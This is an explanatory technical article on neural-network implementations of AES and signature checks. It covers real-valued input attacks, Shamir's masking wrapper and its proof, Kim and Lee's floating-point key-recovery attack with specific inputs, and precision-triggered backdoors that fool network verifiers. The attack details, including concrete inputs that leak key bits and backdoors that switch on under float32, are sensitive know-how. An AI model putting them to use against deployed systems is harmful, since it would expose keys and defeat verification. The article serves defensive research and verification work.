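- **Q.ANT:** In November, this German company ran a language model on its NPU Gen 2+ photonic processor and an AMD graphics processor together. Light computed a Fourier transform that replaced a costly part of the model's attention mechanism. The announcement included no comparative figures for speed or energy use, according to *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026). Astera's *Немецкая Q.ANT показала фотонный процессор для ускорения ИИ* reports that the developers see such chips as co-processors and plan commercial systems for the second half of 2027.
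- **Lumai:** The British company's Iris Nova server runs Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It uses an optical engine for the main mathematics and digital processing for control and software, as ServerNews' *Lumai анонсировала «оптические» ИИ-серверы Iris с фотонными ускорителями инференса* describes.
- **Neurophos:** This American startup's planned chip represents weights in analogue form but uses 4-bit number formats, which have at most 16 values. Most of its energy goes into converting data between light and electronics, and mass production is several years away, according to Jacobs, in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*.

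In systems like these, queries arrive as digital data, so an operator can check them before they reach the optics.

Researchers at the University of Sydney came closer to Shamir's analogue computer with a prototype chip that has trained models built directly into its nanoscale photonic structures. Rzeczpospolita's *Najnowszy chip fotoniczny deklasuje tradycyjne procesory. To przełom w AI?* reports that the chip classified more than 10,000 biomedical images with 90 to 99% accuracy. A cipher needs far higher accuracy. AES-128 computes 1,280 S-box output bits per block, so to get 99% of blocks right, a network that made no other errors could get each of those bits wrong only about once in 128,000 times. No analogue chip appears to run a complete cipher yet.

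If a network received analogue signals, checking its inputs would require an analogue-to-digital converter. Lamport lists this conversion among the places where metastability occurs, so the check could occasionally fail, although enough settling time would make that very unlikely.

### Step activations

A builder who can use other neurons can round perfectly. A perceptron with threshold 1/2 on each of the 128 inputs turns every real number into a bit, and the rest of the AES network can remain a natural implementation. As with signatures, real-valued queries then don't help the attacker, because each one is equivalent to a bit string the attacker could have sent.

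Gradient descent can't work out how to adjust the layers before a perceptron's step, because the step's slope is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. This doesn't matter for a cipher that someone builds by hand, but it does for a larger model that has to learn what inputs to give the cipher.

Binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, have this problem in every layer. Developers usually train them by computing the gradient as if the step had a slope. Binarisation alone does not prevent real-valued input attacks, because the first layer may still receive fractions, as in the perceptron network that accepted (0.5, 0.5) for the four contradictory clauses.

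Someone may convert a perceptron network to ReLUs so that it can run on a chip limited to linear maps and ReLUs. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes that two ReLUs can simulate one threshold neuron if the inputs come from a discrete set. The conversion preserves every output on bits, so tests on bits would not reveal any change, but it brings back the transition zone. For instance, a perceptron can compute (x or y) by testing whether x + y is at least 1. The conversion replaces it with ReLU(x + y) - ReLU(x + y - 1). At (0.3, 0.3), the perceptron outputs 0 and its replacement outputs 0.6.

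### Integer arithmetic

Whole-number arithmetic excludes 0.3 but still allows -7 and 2, which is enough to break an unclipped network because the jitter test around x = 1 also works with a step of 1. This variant does not come from the literature. The attacker sends 0 and 2 and compares the ciphertexts, which are equal if the key bit is 1 and, barring an accidental match, different if it is 0. The attack also works in formats without negative numbers.

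Clipping is a complete defence when the inputs are whole numbers, because ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1) maps every whole number to 0 or 1. The builder only has to rule out overflow. In signed 8-bit arithmetic that wraps around, subtracting 1 from -128 gives 127, so the clipped value would be -127 instead of 0.

A hand-built cipher is easy to convert to integers, since the weights of corner functions with width 1 or 1/2 are already small whole numbers. Trained components need more care. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* trains an S-box network first and then converts its weights to integers for the hardware, trying different levels of precision. The defence also requires the integer 1 to represent the bit 1. Many networks that run on integers use them as codes for fractions. If the 4-bit integer 15 stands for 1, then 5 stands for 1/3, and the attacker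 can input fractions again.

Floating-point numbers are discrete as well, which offers a way around the impossibility proof. Between 1/2 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2^-24 apart, so a ramp can fit its whole transition into one gap:

ReLU(2^24 x - 2^23) - ReLU(2^24 x - 2^23 - 1).

It outputs 0 at 1/2 and 1 at the next larger 32-bit number. A derivation from the format's rounding rules shows that it turns every 32-bit number from 0 to 1 into an exact bit. This result depends on the format, because with the same weights in 64-bit arithmetic, the input 1/2 + 2^-25 gives 1/2. Outside the range from 0 to 1, rounding errors can make even the 32-bit version output 2, so the network has to clamp its inputs first. Kim and Lee also recommend a clamp before the rounding step of the protected AES network, after finding an input that this step fails to turn into a bit.

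## A construction proved secure over the real numbers

No ReLU network can round every input to a bit, but the builder can choose what the network outputs where the rounding fails. Shamir and his co-authors make it output 0 there, whatever the key. Their defence, which Kim and Lee call the Secure Blackbox Transformation, adds a few layers around a network that is correct on bits. These layers don't depend on how the inner network works, so they can be added even to the natural implementation of AES, which is easily broken on its own.

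Shamir says the group at first doubted that any such defence existed, because real-valued queries give the attacker so much extra power. He usually compares these attacks to side-channel attacks, for which nobody knows a perfectly secure solution.

### How the wrapper works

Let F be the original network, with n input entries x1, ..., xn. The wrapper starts by rounding each entry with

STEP(x) = 3(ReLU(x - 1/3) - ReLU(x - 2/3)).

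This ramp outputs 0 for x ≤ 1/3 and 1 for x ≥ 2/3. In between, it outputs a fraction, such as 1/2 at x = 1/2.

Inputs with at least one entry between 1/3 and 2/3 form the danger zone. For two entries, it consists of a vertical and a horizontal strip that cross in the middle of the square and extend to infinity. The strips divide the rest of the plane into four regions, each containing one corner of the square. With n entries there are 2^n such regions. STEP maps every input in a region to the bit string at that region's corner, so F receives only exact bits there.

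F can receive fractions only in the danger zone, so that is where the wrapper has to blank out the result. It uses a trapezoid-shaped function of each entry,

RECT(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1/3) - ReLU(x - 2/3) + ReLU(x - 1),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/3 at x = 1/3, stays there until x = 2/3 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. For x below 0 or above 1, it is 0. The mask adds up these functions:

MASK(x1, ..., xn) = 3(RECT(x1) + ... + RECT(xn)).

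The mask is 0 at every bit string and at least 1 everywhere in the danger zone.

Finally, the wrapper applies STEP to each output of F, subtracts the mask and applies a ReLU. The j-th output of the protected network is

y_j = ReLU(STEP(F_j(STEP(x1), ..., STEP(xn))) - MASK(x1, ..., xn)).

In the danger zone, this subtracts at least 1 from a number that is at most 1, so every output is 0. Shamir compares the design to a theatre that fades to black while stagehands change the furniture, then fades in on the new scene.

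The constants in Shamir's slides need two corrections. The slides use 0.33 and 0.66 for 1/3 and 2/3, which would make STEP(1) equal 0.99 instead of 1. They also define the mask as the sum of the RECT terms, without the factor 3. The proof needs the mask to be at least 1 in the danger zone, and the slides state that it is, but the sum without this factor can be as low as 1/3 there.

### XOR with a mask

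For a small example, let F be the natural implementation of XOR, |x1 - x2|.

| Input | After STEP | XOR | Mask | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| (-7, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As x1 increases from 0 to 1/3, the output falls gradually from 1 to 0. The XOR stays at 1 throughout, because its two input bits don't change. When x1 reaches 0.5, the XOR receives a fraction, but nobody outside the network can see the result.

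The input (0.2, 0.8) lies outside the danger zone, but its output is 0 because the two small deviations add up in the mask. An entry of -7 counts as 0 and leaves the mask at 0.

### What each part prevents

When part of the construction is missing, an attacker can sometimes recover an AES key byte by setting two entries of a plaintext byte to 1/2. This forces the S-box output to 00000000 and reveals the key byte through an ordinary-looking ciphertext. Rounding the inputs doesn't stop the attack.

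With the full wrapper, the two entries make the mask equal to 2, and every output is 0. The following table shows how weaker versions leak the key. These cases follow from the formulas and are not in the slides.

| Missing part | Attacker's input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the inputs | One entry at 0, then at 2 | Equal ciphertexts if the key bit is 1, normally different ones if it is 0 |
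| Mask | Two entries at 1/2 | The exact ciphertext |
| Factor 3 in the mask | Two entries at 1/2 | The ciphertext with 1/3 in place of each 1 |
| Final ReLU | Two entries at 1/2 | The ciphertext with 2 subtracted from each bit |

Ordinary clipping could not replace STEP on the inputs. For an input of 0.9, the mask subtracts only 0.3, so the output is still visible. Clipping would pass 0.9 to the first XOR, and if the S-box has narrow corner functions, the attacker could run the test for absorbing inputs again, allowing for the 0.3. STEP turns 0.9 into exactly 1, so no deviation reaches the S-box.

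Only some inner networks need the output STEP, although Shamir calls every filter crucial. A natural implementation built from corner functions of width 1 or less doesn't need it. Inside the cube, at most two of the corner functions in a sum are positive at the same point, and their values add up to at most 1. The inputs to every later layer and the final outputs therefore stay between 0 and 1, even when the plaintext contains fractions.

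A wrapper for arbitrary networks can't rely on that. Suppose someone adds 10 times the following term to an output of the inner network if a certain key bit is 1:

ReLU(x1) - 2ReLU(x1 - 1/2) + ReLU(x1 - 1).

The term is 0 at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, so the network remains correct on bits. At x1 = 1/2, the term adds 5 to the output, which a mask of 1 can't hide. Without STEP, the attacker would see an output of at least 4 if the key bit is 1 and 0 if it isn't. STEP removes this difference by cutting the output to 1 before the subtraction.

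The output STEP also corrects small errors. If the inner network returns 0.98 instead of 1, or 0.1 instead of 0, STEP restores the exact bit. The wrapper therefore gives exactly correct outputs even when the inner network, such as one with trained components, has errors below 1/3 on bit-valued inputs.

### Proof of correctness

The construction is correct on bit-valued inputs. The input STEP returns the same bits, because STEP(0) = 0 and STEP(1) = 1. F then computes the right output bits, and the output STEP leaves them unchanged. The mask is 0, and the final ReLU maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

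### Proof of security

The protected network is secure if someone without the key can simulate it, meaning they can compute its answer to any real-valued query from ordinary encryptions.

Given a query x, the simulator computes M = MASK(x), which requires only x. There are two cases.

If M is at least 1, which covers the whole danger zone, the answer is 0 in every position because the output STEP never exceeds 1. So the simulator needs no encryption in this case.

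If the mask M is less than 1, no entry lies between 1/3 and 2/3, since a single such entry would make M at least 1. The simulator replaces every entry below 1/3 with 0 and every entry above 2/3 with 1, which gives the bit string b that F receives in the real network. It then requests the encryption c of b and returns ReLU(c_j - M) in each position j, which is 1 - M where c_j is 1 and 0 where c_j is 0.

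Shamir's sample plaintext begins with 0.3, -7 and π. If the other 125 entries are bits, these three round to 0, 0 and 1, and the mask is 3 x 0.3 = 0.9. The simulator encrypts the rounded block with ordinary AES and replaces every 1 in the ciphertext with 0.1. The protected network would return exactly the same 128 numbers.

The simulation is exact. It handles queries one at a time, so it also works when the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. An attacker who recovers the key from the protected network with q real-valued queries can therefore recover it from ordinary AES with at most q chosen plaintexts and the same chance of success. The simulation adds a few comparisons and additions per query.

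The proof holds for any cipher and for attackers with unlimited computing power. It doesn't use the structure of F, so the wrapper hides all of F's weights, not only the key. This helps against attempts to copy a network.

### The earlier attacks on a protected network

Each attack on the natural implementation depends on comparing outputs that behave differently for different keys. The simulation predicts what the same queries return from a protected AES network, where c is the ciphertext of the base plaintext.

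| Attack | Queries | Answers, for every key |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter in both directions | An entry at 0.1 and at -0.1 | 0.7 times c, and c |
| Jitter in whole numbers | An entry at 0 and at 2 | The ciphertexts of two ordinary plaintexts |
| Search for an absorbing S-box input | An entry at 1 and at 0.9 | c, and 0.7 times c |
| S-box output forced to 0 | Two entries at 1/2 | All zeros |

In the jitter attack, the two ciphertexts now differ for both values of the key bit, unless c is all zeros. The test for absorbing inputs likewise gives the same result for all 256 candidates.

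A protected network does react to jitter, and the attacker can measure the slope. Moving one input entry away from its bit value, within the cube, lowers each output of 1 at a rate of 3 and leaves each output of 0 unchanged. The slope therefore gives the attacker only the ciphertext bit, which they could have read without jitter.

### A sum of 2^127 corner functions

The formula also implies that, inside the cube, the protected network computes exactly the same function as the simplest construction with one corner function of width 1/3 for every plaintext whose output bit is 1. The slides don't mention this connection.

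At a point whose summed distance d from its nearest corner is less than 1/3, the mask is 3d, so the output is 1 - 3d if the corner's ciphertext bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. A corner function of width 1/3 also equals 1 - 3d there, and no other corner is close enough to contribute. If the distance from every corner is at least 1/3, the mask is at least 1, so the output is 0, and so are all the corner functions. Outside the cube, STEP and RECT give the same values as if the network had clipped the input first.

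This sum is too large to write down for AES, because each ciphertext bit would need 2^127 neurons. The wrapper obtains the same function from a small network and removes the intermediate fractions that made that network insecure. Every S-box in the natural implementation has its own corner functions, and their behaviour between corners exposes the bytes inside the cipher. In the large sum, the corners are whole plaintexts, so the network's behaviour near a corner depends only on that plaintext's ciphertext.

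The output is 0 over nearly the whole cube. Points close enough to a corner to have a mask below 1 make up (2/3)^n/n! of the cube's volume, which is 2/9 for two inputs and about 10^-238 for 128 inputs. An attacker who picks random points inside the cube would see only zeros.

### An earlier version in learning theory

The idea of combining a ramp with a mask is older than the defence. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, studied which functions no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Many hardness results concerned inputs made of bits, and Daniely and Vardi wanted one for ReLU networks whose inputs are drawn from a normal distribution.

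Chen and colleagues set out the method in a form close to the protected network:

ReLU(f(N1(z)) - (N2(z1) + ... + N2(zn))).

Here f is a function on bits that is hard to learn, and the sign of each real input entry encodes a bit. N1 is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 in a narrow zone around 0. N2 stays at its maximum of 1 throughout that zone and falls to 0 on either side. RECT multiplied by 3 has the same maximum.

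The proof also uses a simulation. Anyone can take a labeled example whose input is made of bits, replace each bit with a random number of the matching sign, and subtract the mask from the label. The result is a correct example for the real-valued network. An algorithm that learned the network from such examples would therefore also learn f, and learning f is assumed to be hard.

In 2022, Chen and colleagues extended the argument to learners who may query the network at any real-valued point. They start from a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key and which nobody can efficiently tell apart from a random function. If networks with L hidden layers can compute such functions, no efficient learner can approximate all networks with L + 2 hidden layers, even with real-valued queries. The result is close in substance to the security theorem for ciphers, but they used it to show a limit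 of learning.

Because the learning theorists' inputs are random, their mask needed a thin zone and hence large weights. A cipher's legitimate inputs are exact bits, which never fall in the middle of the interval. The builder can therefore blank out a third of the interval, and the largest weight in STEP is 3.

Chen and colleagues' formula also has no equivalent of the output STEP. It blanks out the zone only if f stays at or below 1 on fractional inputs, which is not guaranteed for an arbitrary network.

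### Protected signature checks

Shamir uses the same wrapper for VERIFY, the signature check. Since VERIFY has no key to hide, he instead proves that any real-valued signature the protected network accepts leads directly to a valid signature made of bits.

Suppose the message M consists of bits and the protected network outputs 1 for a real-valued signature S'. Then the mask must be 0, because the network subtracts it from the output STEP, which never exceeds 1. RECT is 0 only at or below 0 and at or above 1, so every entry of S' is either at most 0 or at least 1. The forger replaces the entries that are at most 0 with 0 and the rest with 1. The inner network received exactly these bits and output 1, so they form a valid signature for M. A forger who can break the protected network can therefore break the signature scheme with one extra comparison per entry.

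The argument doesn't depend on the system's threshold for accepting a signature. If the system accepts every output above 1/2, the mask must be below 1/2. Then no entry of S' is in the danger zone, and rounding again gives a valid signature.

The wrapper stops both forgeries against the four contradictory clauses. At (0.5, 0.5), the mask is 2 and the output is 0. The forgery outside the square, (7/6, 7/6), fails because STEP turns it into (1, 1), which violates the last clause.

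The wrapper fills a gap in the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose proof covers threshold neurons but not ReLUs. A ReLU version could read the signs of the input entries with a ramp around 0 and mask the surrounding zone, where an output of 0 would mean that the backdoor stays off. This would not work for Kalavasis and colleagues, because the circuit they convert contains the classifier itself. A classifier has to give a useful answer for every image, so its output can't be masked whenever a pixel value falls between two digits.

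Protected verification counts -7 as 0 and 7 as 1, so every valid signature has infinitely many real-valued versions that the network accepts. The same applies to the message if the attacker can send real numbers there. Suppose a company signs a loan application in which one entry is 1, and an attacker changes that entry to 7. The signature check still returns 1, but a classifier that reads the unrounded message receives 7. This is not a forgery in the sense of the proof, because the signature is valid for the rounded message. To prevent this, the rest of the system should use the rounded message. If it keeps a list of used or forbidden inputs, it should also compare rounded bits.

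### Neurons and running time

According to Shamir and his co-authors, the wrapper needs a constant number of extra layers, and extra neurons in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs. In the formula, RECT uses four ReLUs per input and STEP reuses two of them, so one layer with four neurons per input computes both. Each output needs two neurons for the second STEP and one for the final ReLU.

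For AES, which has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, the wrapper adds 4 x 128 + 3 x 128 = 896 neurons in three extra layers. This is about half a percent of the 163,840 neurons in the S-boxes alone. If the hardware doesn't support skip connections, one more neuron in each layer of the inner network can carry the mask to the end. The mask is never negative, so the ReLUs leave it unchanged.

In the benchmark that Shamir and his co-authors published with their code, protection increased the encryption time by 2.8% for a single block and by 0.3% for a batch of 10,000. Both increases were roughly a hundredth of a millisecond, which suggests that most of the extra time is spent starting a few more layers, regardless of the number of blocks. The 0.3% increase is weak evidence on its own, because the throughput of the simple AES network varied by about 0.9% between runs.

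A second benchmark compares protected AES with language models. GPT-2 Large is an older model with 774 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B is about ten times as large. The last column is calculated from the published times.

| Workload | Protected AES | Language model | AES share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AES blocks, with GPT-2 Large | 11.1 ms | 539 ms | 2% |
| 2,048 tokens, with GPT-2 Large | 6.18 ms | 30.1 ms | 17% |
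| 2,048 tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B | 6.18 ms | 1.79 s | 0.3% |

The 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, that the language model processes correspond to about 512 AES blocks. Encrypting the input would thus add almost nothing to a large model's running time, and the added share should be even smaller for models above 8 billion parameters. For a small model with a short input, the added time is noticeable. AES took more than half as long for 512 blocks as for 10,000, so fixed overhead again seems to account for most of the time.

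These times measure the cipher and the wrapper together, so they don't show how much time the protection adds. They also don't match the first benchmark, in which the simple network decrypted 10,000 blocks in 5.4 milliseconds. An overhead of 0.3% can't explain a twofold difference, and the documentation gives no other reason. The hardware or the measuring method may have differed. The small neuron count still supports the claim that the wrapper adds little computation.

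### What the theorem assumes

The attacker must not see the weights, because anyone who can read them can read the key, and the wrapper doesn't encrypt or disguise anything. The thresholds and the mask can be public. If the key arrives as extra inputs instead, as in an earlier version of Shamir's talk, the attacker must not be able to see or change those inputs. The attacker must also have no access to the layers in between, because anyone who could feed numbers into the network after the first STEP would be attacking the unprotected implementation.

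Another assumption is that legitimate inputs are exact bits, the only inputs the proof of correctness covers. The mask is sensitive to small errors because it adds them up over all entries. If each of the 128 entries is off by 1/384 (about 0.0026) towards the inside of the cube, the mask reaches 1 and the whole output becomes 0. Errors in the other direction, such as -0.1 instead of 0, have no effect. This problem never arises when an ordinary program sends the bits, but it might arise constantly when the cipher takes its input from other network layers.

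Replacing each entry x with 1.5x - 0.25 before the first layer, a change derived here from the formulas, would make the network more tolerant of input errors. This moves 0 to -0.25 and 1 to 1.25, where the mask is still 0. Every entry can then be off by up to 1/6 without changing the output. The security proof still works, since the simulator can apply the same public formula to the query. The mask of Daniely and Vardi already has this tolerance, because it fades to 0 a short distance from the threshold.

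Even with this change, gradient descent would have trouble training the layers that feed the cipher. STEP is flat outside the danger zone, and the final ReLU is off inside it. The only slope that reaches the earlier layers comes from the mask, and it depends on whether the entries are close to bits, not on which bits would give a better result. This is hard to avoid in a secure construction, because a more informative slope could also help an attacker.

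Finally, the theorem assumes exact real arithmetic. The proof requires STEP to return exactly 0 or 1 for every entry outside the danger zone, however large the entry is. Kim and Lee found that this fails in the floating-point formats that neural networks use.

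## A floating-point attack on the protected AES network

The security proof for protected AES assumes exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of digits. In September 2026, Kim and Lee exploited this rounding to recover the first round key of protected AES-128, and therefore the whole key, in 128 chosen queries. The back-to-back attack on the unprotected network needs 256 queries.

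### Numbers with gaps between them

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that places the binary point. The common 32-bit format, float32, has 24 significant digits. Larger numbers need more of these digits for their whole part, which leaves fewer for the fraction, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.0000001, and it doubles at every power of two. Between 2,097,152 and 4,194,304 it is 0.25, and from 16,777,216 (2^24) it is 2.

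Familiar rules of algebra fail as a result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^24 + 1 - 2^24. The answer is 0 in float32, which cannot represent 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24, but 1 in the 64-bit format, float64. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 - 2^24 + 1 is 1 in both formats.

The defence depends on cancellation. For a large input x, STEP subtracts x - 2/3 from x - 1/3, which should leave exactly 1/3, and then multiplies by 3 to get 1.

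### An input that STEP turns into 1.5

In float32, the numbers around 3,000,000 are 0.25 apart. When x is 3,000,000, x - 1/3 is 2,999,999.666..., which rounds to 2,999,999.75, and x - 2/3 is 2,999,999.333..., which rounds to 2,999,999.25. The rounded values are 0.5 apart instead of 1/3, so STEP returns 3 x 0.5 = 1.5.

The mask should hide any input that STEP fails to turn into a bit, but here it is 0:

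RECT(3,000,000) = 3,000,000 - 2,999,999.75 - 2,999,999.25 + 2,999,999 = 0.

The two rounding errors have opposite signs. They cancel in RECT, which subtracts both rounded numbers, but add up in STEP, which subtracts one from the other.

Other large inputs give different results. Over the real numbers, STEP would return 1 for every input in this table.

| Input x | Gap | x - 1/3 rounds to | x - 2/3 rounds to | STEP | Mask |
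|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | 0.125 | x - 0.375 | x - 0.625 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.25 | x - 0.25 | x - 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.5 | x - 0.5 | x - 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | x | x - 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 40,000,000 | 4 | x | x | 0 | 0 |

An input of 5,000,000 contradicts the proof but does no harm, because the cipher still receives a bit. The inputs that produce 0.75, 1.5 or 3 send the cipher a number that is not a bit, and the mask does not hide the result.

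In their abstract, Kim and Lee likewise attribute the attack to an input value that the defence fails to round to a bit. They do not give the value there or explain how the rounding fails. The example here is reconstructed from Shamir's formulas, with 1/3 and 2/3 in place of his rounded constants, and the published attack may use a different number.

### Reading the key bit

To test one key bit, the attacker sends 3,000,000 in that position and 0 everywhere else. The first XOR computes |1.5 - k|, which is 1.5 if the key bit k is 0 and 0.5 if it is 1. Suppose the tested bit is the first in its key byte, the other seven bits are 0, and the S-box has corner functions of width 1. The S-box table then gives these outputs.

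| Key bit | After the XOR | The eight S-box outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3, 3, 1.5, 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

If the key bit is 1, all later values stay between 0 and 1. Any lookup table that receives two or more inputs equal to 1/2 outputs only zeros, so the network is usually computing on exact bits again after the second round's S-boxes. Its output looks like an ordinary ciphertext, with about as many 1s as 0s.

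If the key bit is 0, the S-box input lies outside the cube, where corner functions have no upper limit. Each later S-box sums dozens of these functions, and by a rough estimate the values grow at least tenfold per round. They pass 2^25 (about 34 million) before the final layers. Above that value, the output STEP returns 0 in float32, so the ciphertext should consist almost entirely of zeros.

The attacker can therefore read each key bit from a single answer, which fits Kim and Lee's total of 128 queries.

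### Higher precision moves the value

Kim and Lee found a suitable input value in each of four formats and confirmed the key recovery in all of them. The formulas show why extra digits don't prevent the attack. Every format has a range in which the gap is 0.25, and STEP returns 1.5 for whole numbers in that range. Extra digits only move the range to larger numbers.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Where the gap is 0.25 | Input that STEP turns into 1.5 |
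|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 32 to 64 | 40 |
| float16 | 11 | 256 to 512 | 300 |
| float32 | 24 | 2,097,152 to 4,194,304 | 3,000,000 |
| float64 | 53 | 1.1 x 10^15 to 2.3 x 10^15 | 1.5 x 10^15 |

In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, an input of 40 is enough.

Rearranging the formula also moves the problem to other inputs. A builder could compute ReLU(3x - 1) - ReLU(3x - 2) instead. This version handles x = 3,000,000 correctly, because float32 represents 9,000,000 and the whole numbers just below it exactly. But at x = 6,000,000 the number 3x - 1 = 17,999,999 falls halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds up to 18,000,000, while 3x - 2 is exact. The result is 2, and |2 - k| again depends on the key bit.

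### The clamp

Kim and Lee block the attack with a clamp before the rounding step. The clamp keeps every finite input between 0 and 1 in the format the network uses. An input of 3,000,000 becomes 1 before STEP subtracts anything from it, so there are no large numbers to cancel.

The clamp leaves bits unchanged, so the network still computes the same cipher. The proof over the real numbers also still holds, because clamping the inputs first does not change the outputs of STEP or RECT in exact arithmetic.

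The usual clipping formula, ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1), does not quite meet this requirement, because it has a cancellation of its own. For x = 18,000,002 in float32, x - 1 rounds to 18,000,000 and the formula returns 2. A safer version, derived here, is

1 - ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)).

For large x, the outer ReLU receives a negative number and returns 0, so the result is exactly 1 however badly 1 - x was rounded. This takes two neurons per input, or 256 for AES. The restriction to finite inputs is probably due to matrix multiplication. Floating-point formats include a value for infinity, and multiplying it by a weight of 0 gives "not a number" (NaN), which then spreads to every neuron in the layer.

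The clamped inputs must go to the mask as well as to STEP. If the network computes each RECT separately in float32, an unclamped entry of 18,000,002 gives RECT = -2 and contributes -6 to the mask. An attacker could add this entry to the old query, whose two entries at 1/2 together raise the mask by 2. The mask would then total -4, and the network would return the ciphertext it was supposed to hide, with 4 added to every bit.

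### Proofs about networks that nobody runs

Researchers who verify neural networks have the same problem. A typical verifier tries to prove that a classifier assigns the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. A verifier is sound if it never confirms a false property. Szász and his co-authors argue that soundness for the exact network does not imply soundness for the deployed one, because the two compute different functions.

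They demonstrated this with backdoors that react to the computer running the network instead of the input. One backdoor uses a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 to detect whether the network is running in float32 or float64. When they added it to a classifier for handwritten digits, the network labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in float64 but only 0.11% in float32, where the backdoor switched on.

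Other backdoors detect the order in which the computer adds numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. With PyTorch on a graphics card, one network was 98.11% accurate on batches of ten images and 0.11% accurate on single images.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All missed both the precision backdoor and the hardest order backdoor, though the latter never switched on in the eight environments tested. The team does not offer a sound alternative, which they expect would need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

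Their attacker is more powerful than Kim and Lee's in one respect, since planting a backdoor requires control over the weights. The AES attacker cannot change the weights but can send input values in the millions. Image verifiers usually consider only small changes to pixel values, which leaves much less room for this kind of cancellation.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much it matters to control the weights. He examined a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. On three ordinary float32 networks, he found false certificates only for changes of about 0.000002 or less, which are too small to matter. His search of the test images found none at the standard distances.

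Murray then added a constant of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the output layer subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic, the change cancels almost completely. In float32, rounding with the large constant removes the last digits of the real signal, much as 3,000,000 does in STEP. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

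### Guarantees that hold in floating point

Murray also built a certifier that accounts for rounding. The older method looks at the margin, the lead of the winning label's score over another label's score. It approves an image if the margin exceeds L times e, where L limits how fast the margin can change and e is the permitted distance. Murray subtracts two more terms:

margin - L x e - (rounding error at the image) - (largest rounding error within distance e) > 0.

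The certifier bounds these errors layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds some of its own. A separate check rules out overflow. Murray proved the method correct in the proof checker Rocq, but the proof does not cover the Python program that applies it. The certifier rejected every false certificate found earlier.

The share of certified images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50% for handwritten digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a float64 run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. In float16, the error bounds were so large that the method certified nothing.

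Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues for this because common exchange formats for networks leave out details that affect rounding. The few existing studies mostly write the network as C code and treat the task as software verification. According to Murray, the benchmark in that paper has networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and current tools solve few of its cases. The S-boxes of AES-128 alone have about 1.5 million weights and constants, though most are copies of each other.

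*TorchLean* (2026) uses one description of a network, written for the proof checker Lean, for both execution and proof, to prevent a proof about one object from being applied to another. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that polynomial memory is enough to verify floating-point networks if the exponent has a fixed length, though this bound still allows exponential running time.

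Zamir (2026) proves in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* that checking each layer separately and accepting small deviations does not work in general. Any network has an equivalent version with extra neurons that are always 0 in exact arithmetic. Each layer doubles whatever these neurons contain, and the last layer adds it to the output. With 20 layers and a permitted deviation of 0.001 per layer, a weight of about 0.15 in the last layer lets an adversary steer the outputs to any values between -20 and 20. Zamir assumes that the adversary can choose the deviations freely, which a user cannot do with real rounding errors.

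### What a proof for protected AES would need

Kim and Lee leave open whether the construction as a whole can be given a finite-precision guarantee. Bounds like Murray's would not be enough. A classifier tolerates rounding errors smaller than its margin, but here even a tiny error could leak information about the key, because an attacker can read the last digit of an output as easily as the first. A proof must show either that rounding errors reveal nothing about the key or that none occur where they could reveal it. The following observations are derived from the formulas and are not in the literature.

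The clamp alone does not make STEP exact. In float32, evaluating the original formula as written gives STEP(1) = 0.99999994 and STEP(0.99999994) = 1.0000001. The output STEP is therefore not completely flat near 1, and a tiny deviation inside the cipher could change the last digits of the ciphertext. It is unclear whether these digits could reveal a key.

Moving the factor 3 inside the ReLUs removes this error. For clamped inputs, ReLU(3x - 1) - ReLU(3x - 2) returns exactly 0 or 1 outside the danger zone if the hardware rounds 3x before subtracting. The natural implementation of AES then works with small whole numbers, which all four formats represent exactly.

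The mask adds up hundreds of terms, and in floating point some orders of addition could give 0.99999 where the proof requires at least 1. Every 1 in the hidden ciphertext would then appear as 0.00001. Multiplying the RECT terms by 4 instead of 3 would give the mask the margin it needs by raising the minimum to 4/3, without affecting the proof over the real numbers.

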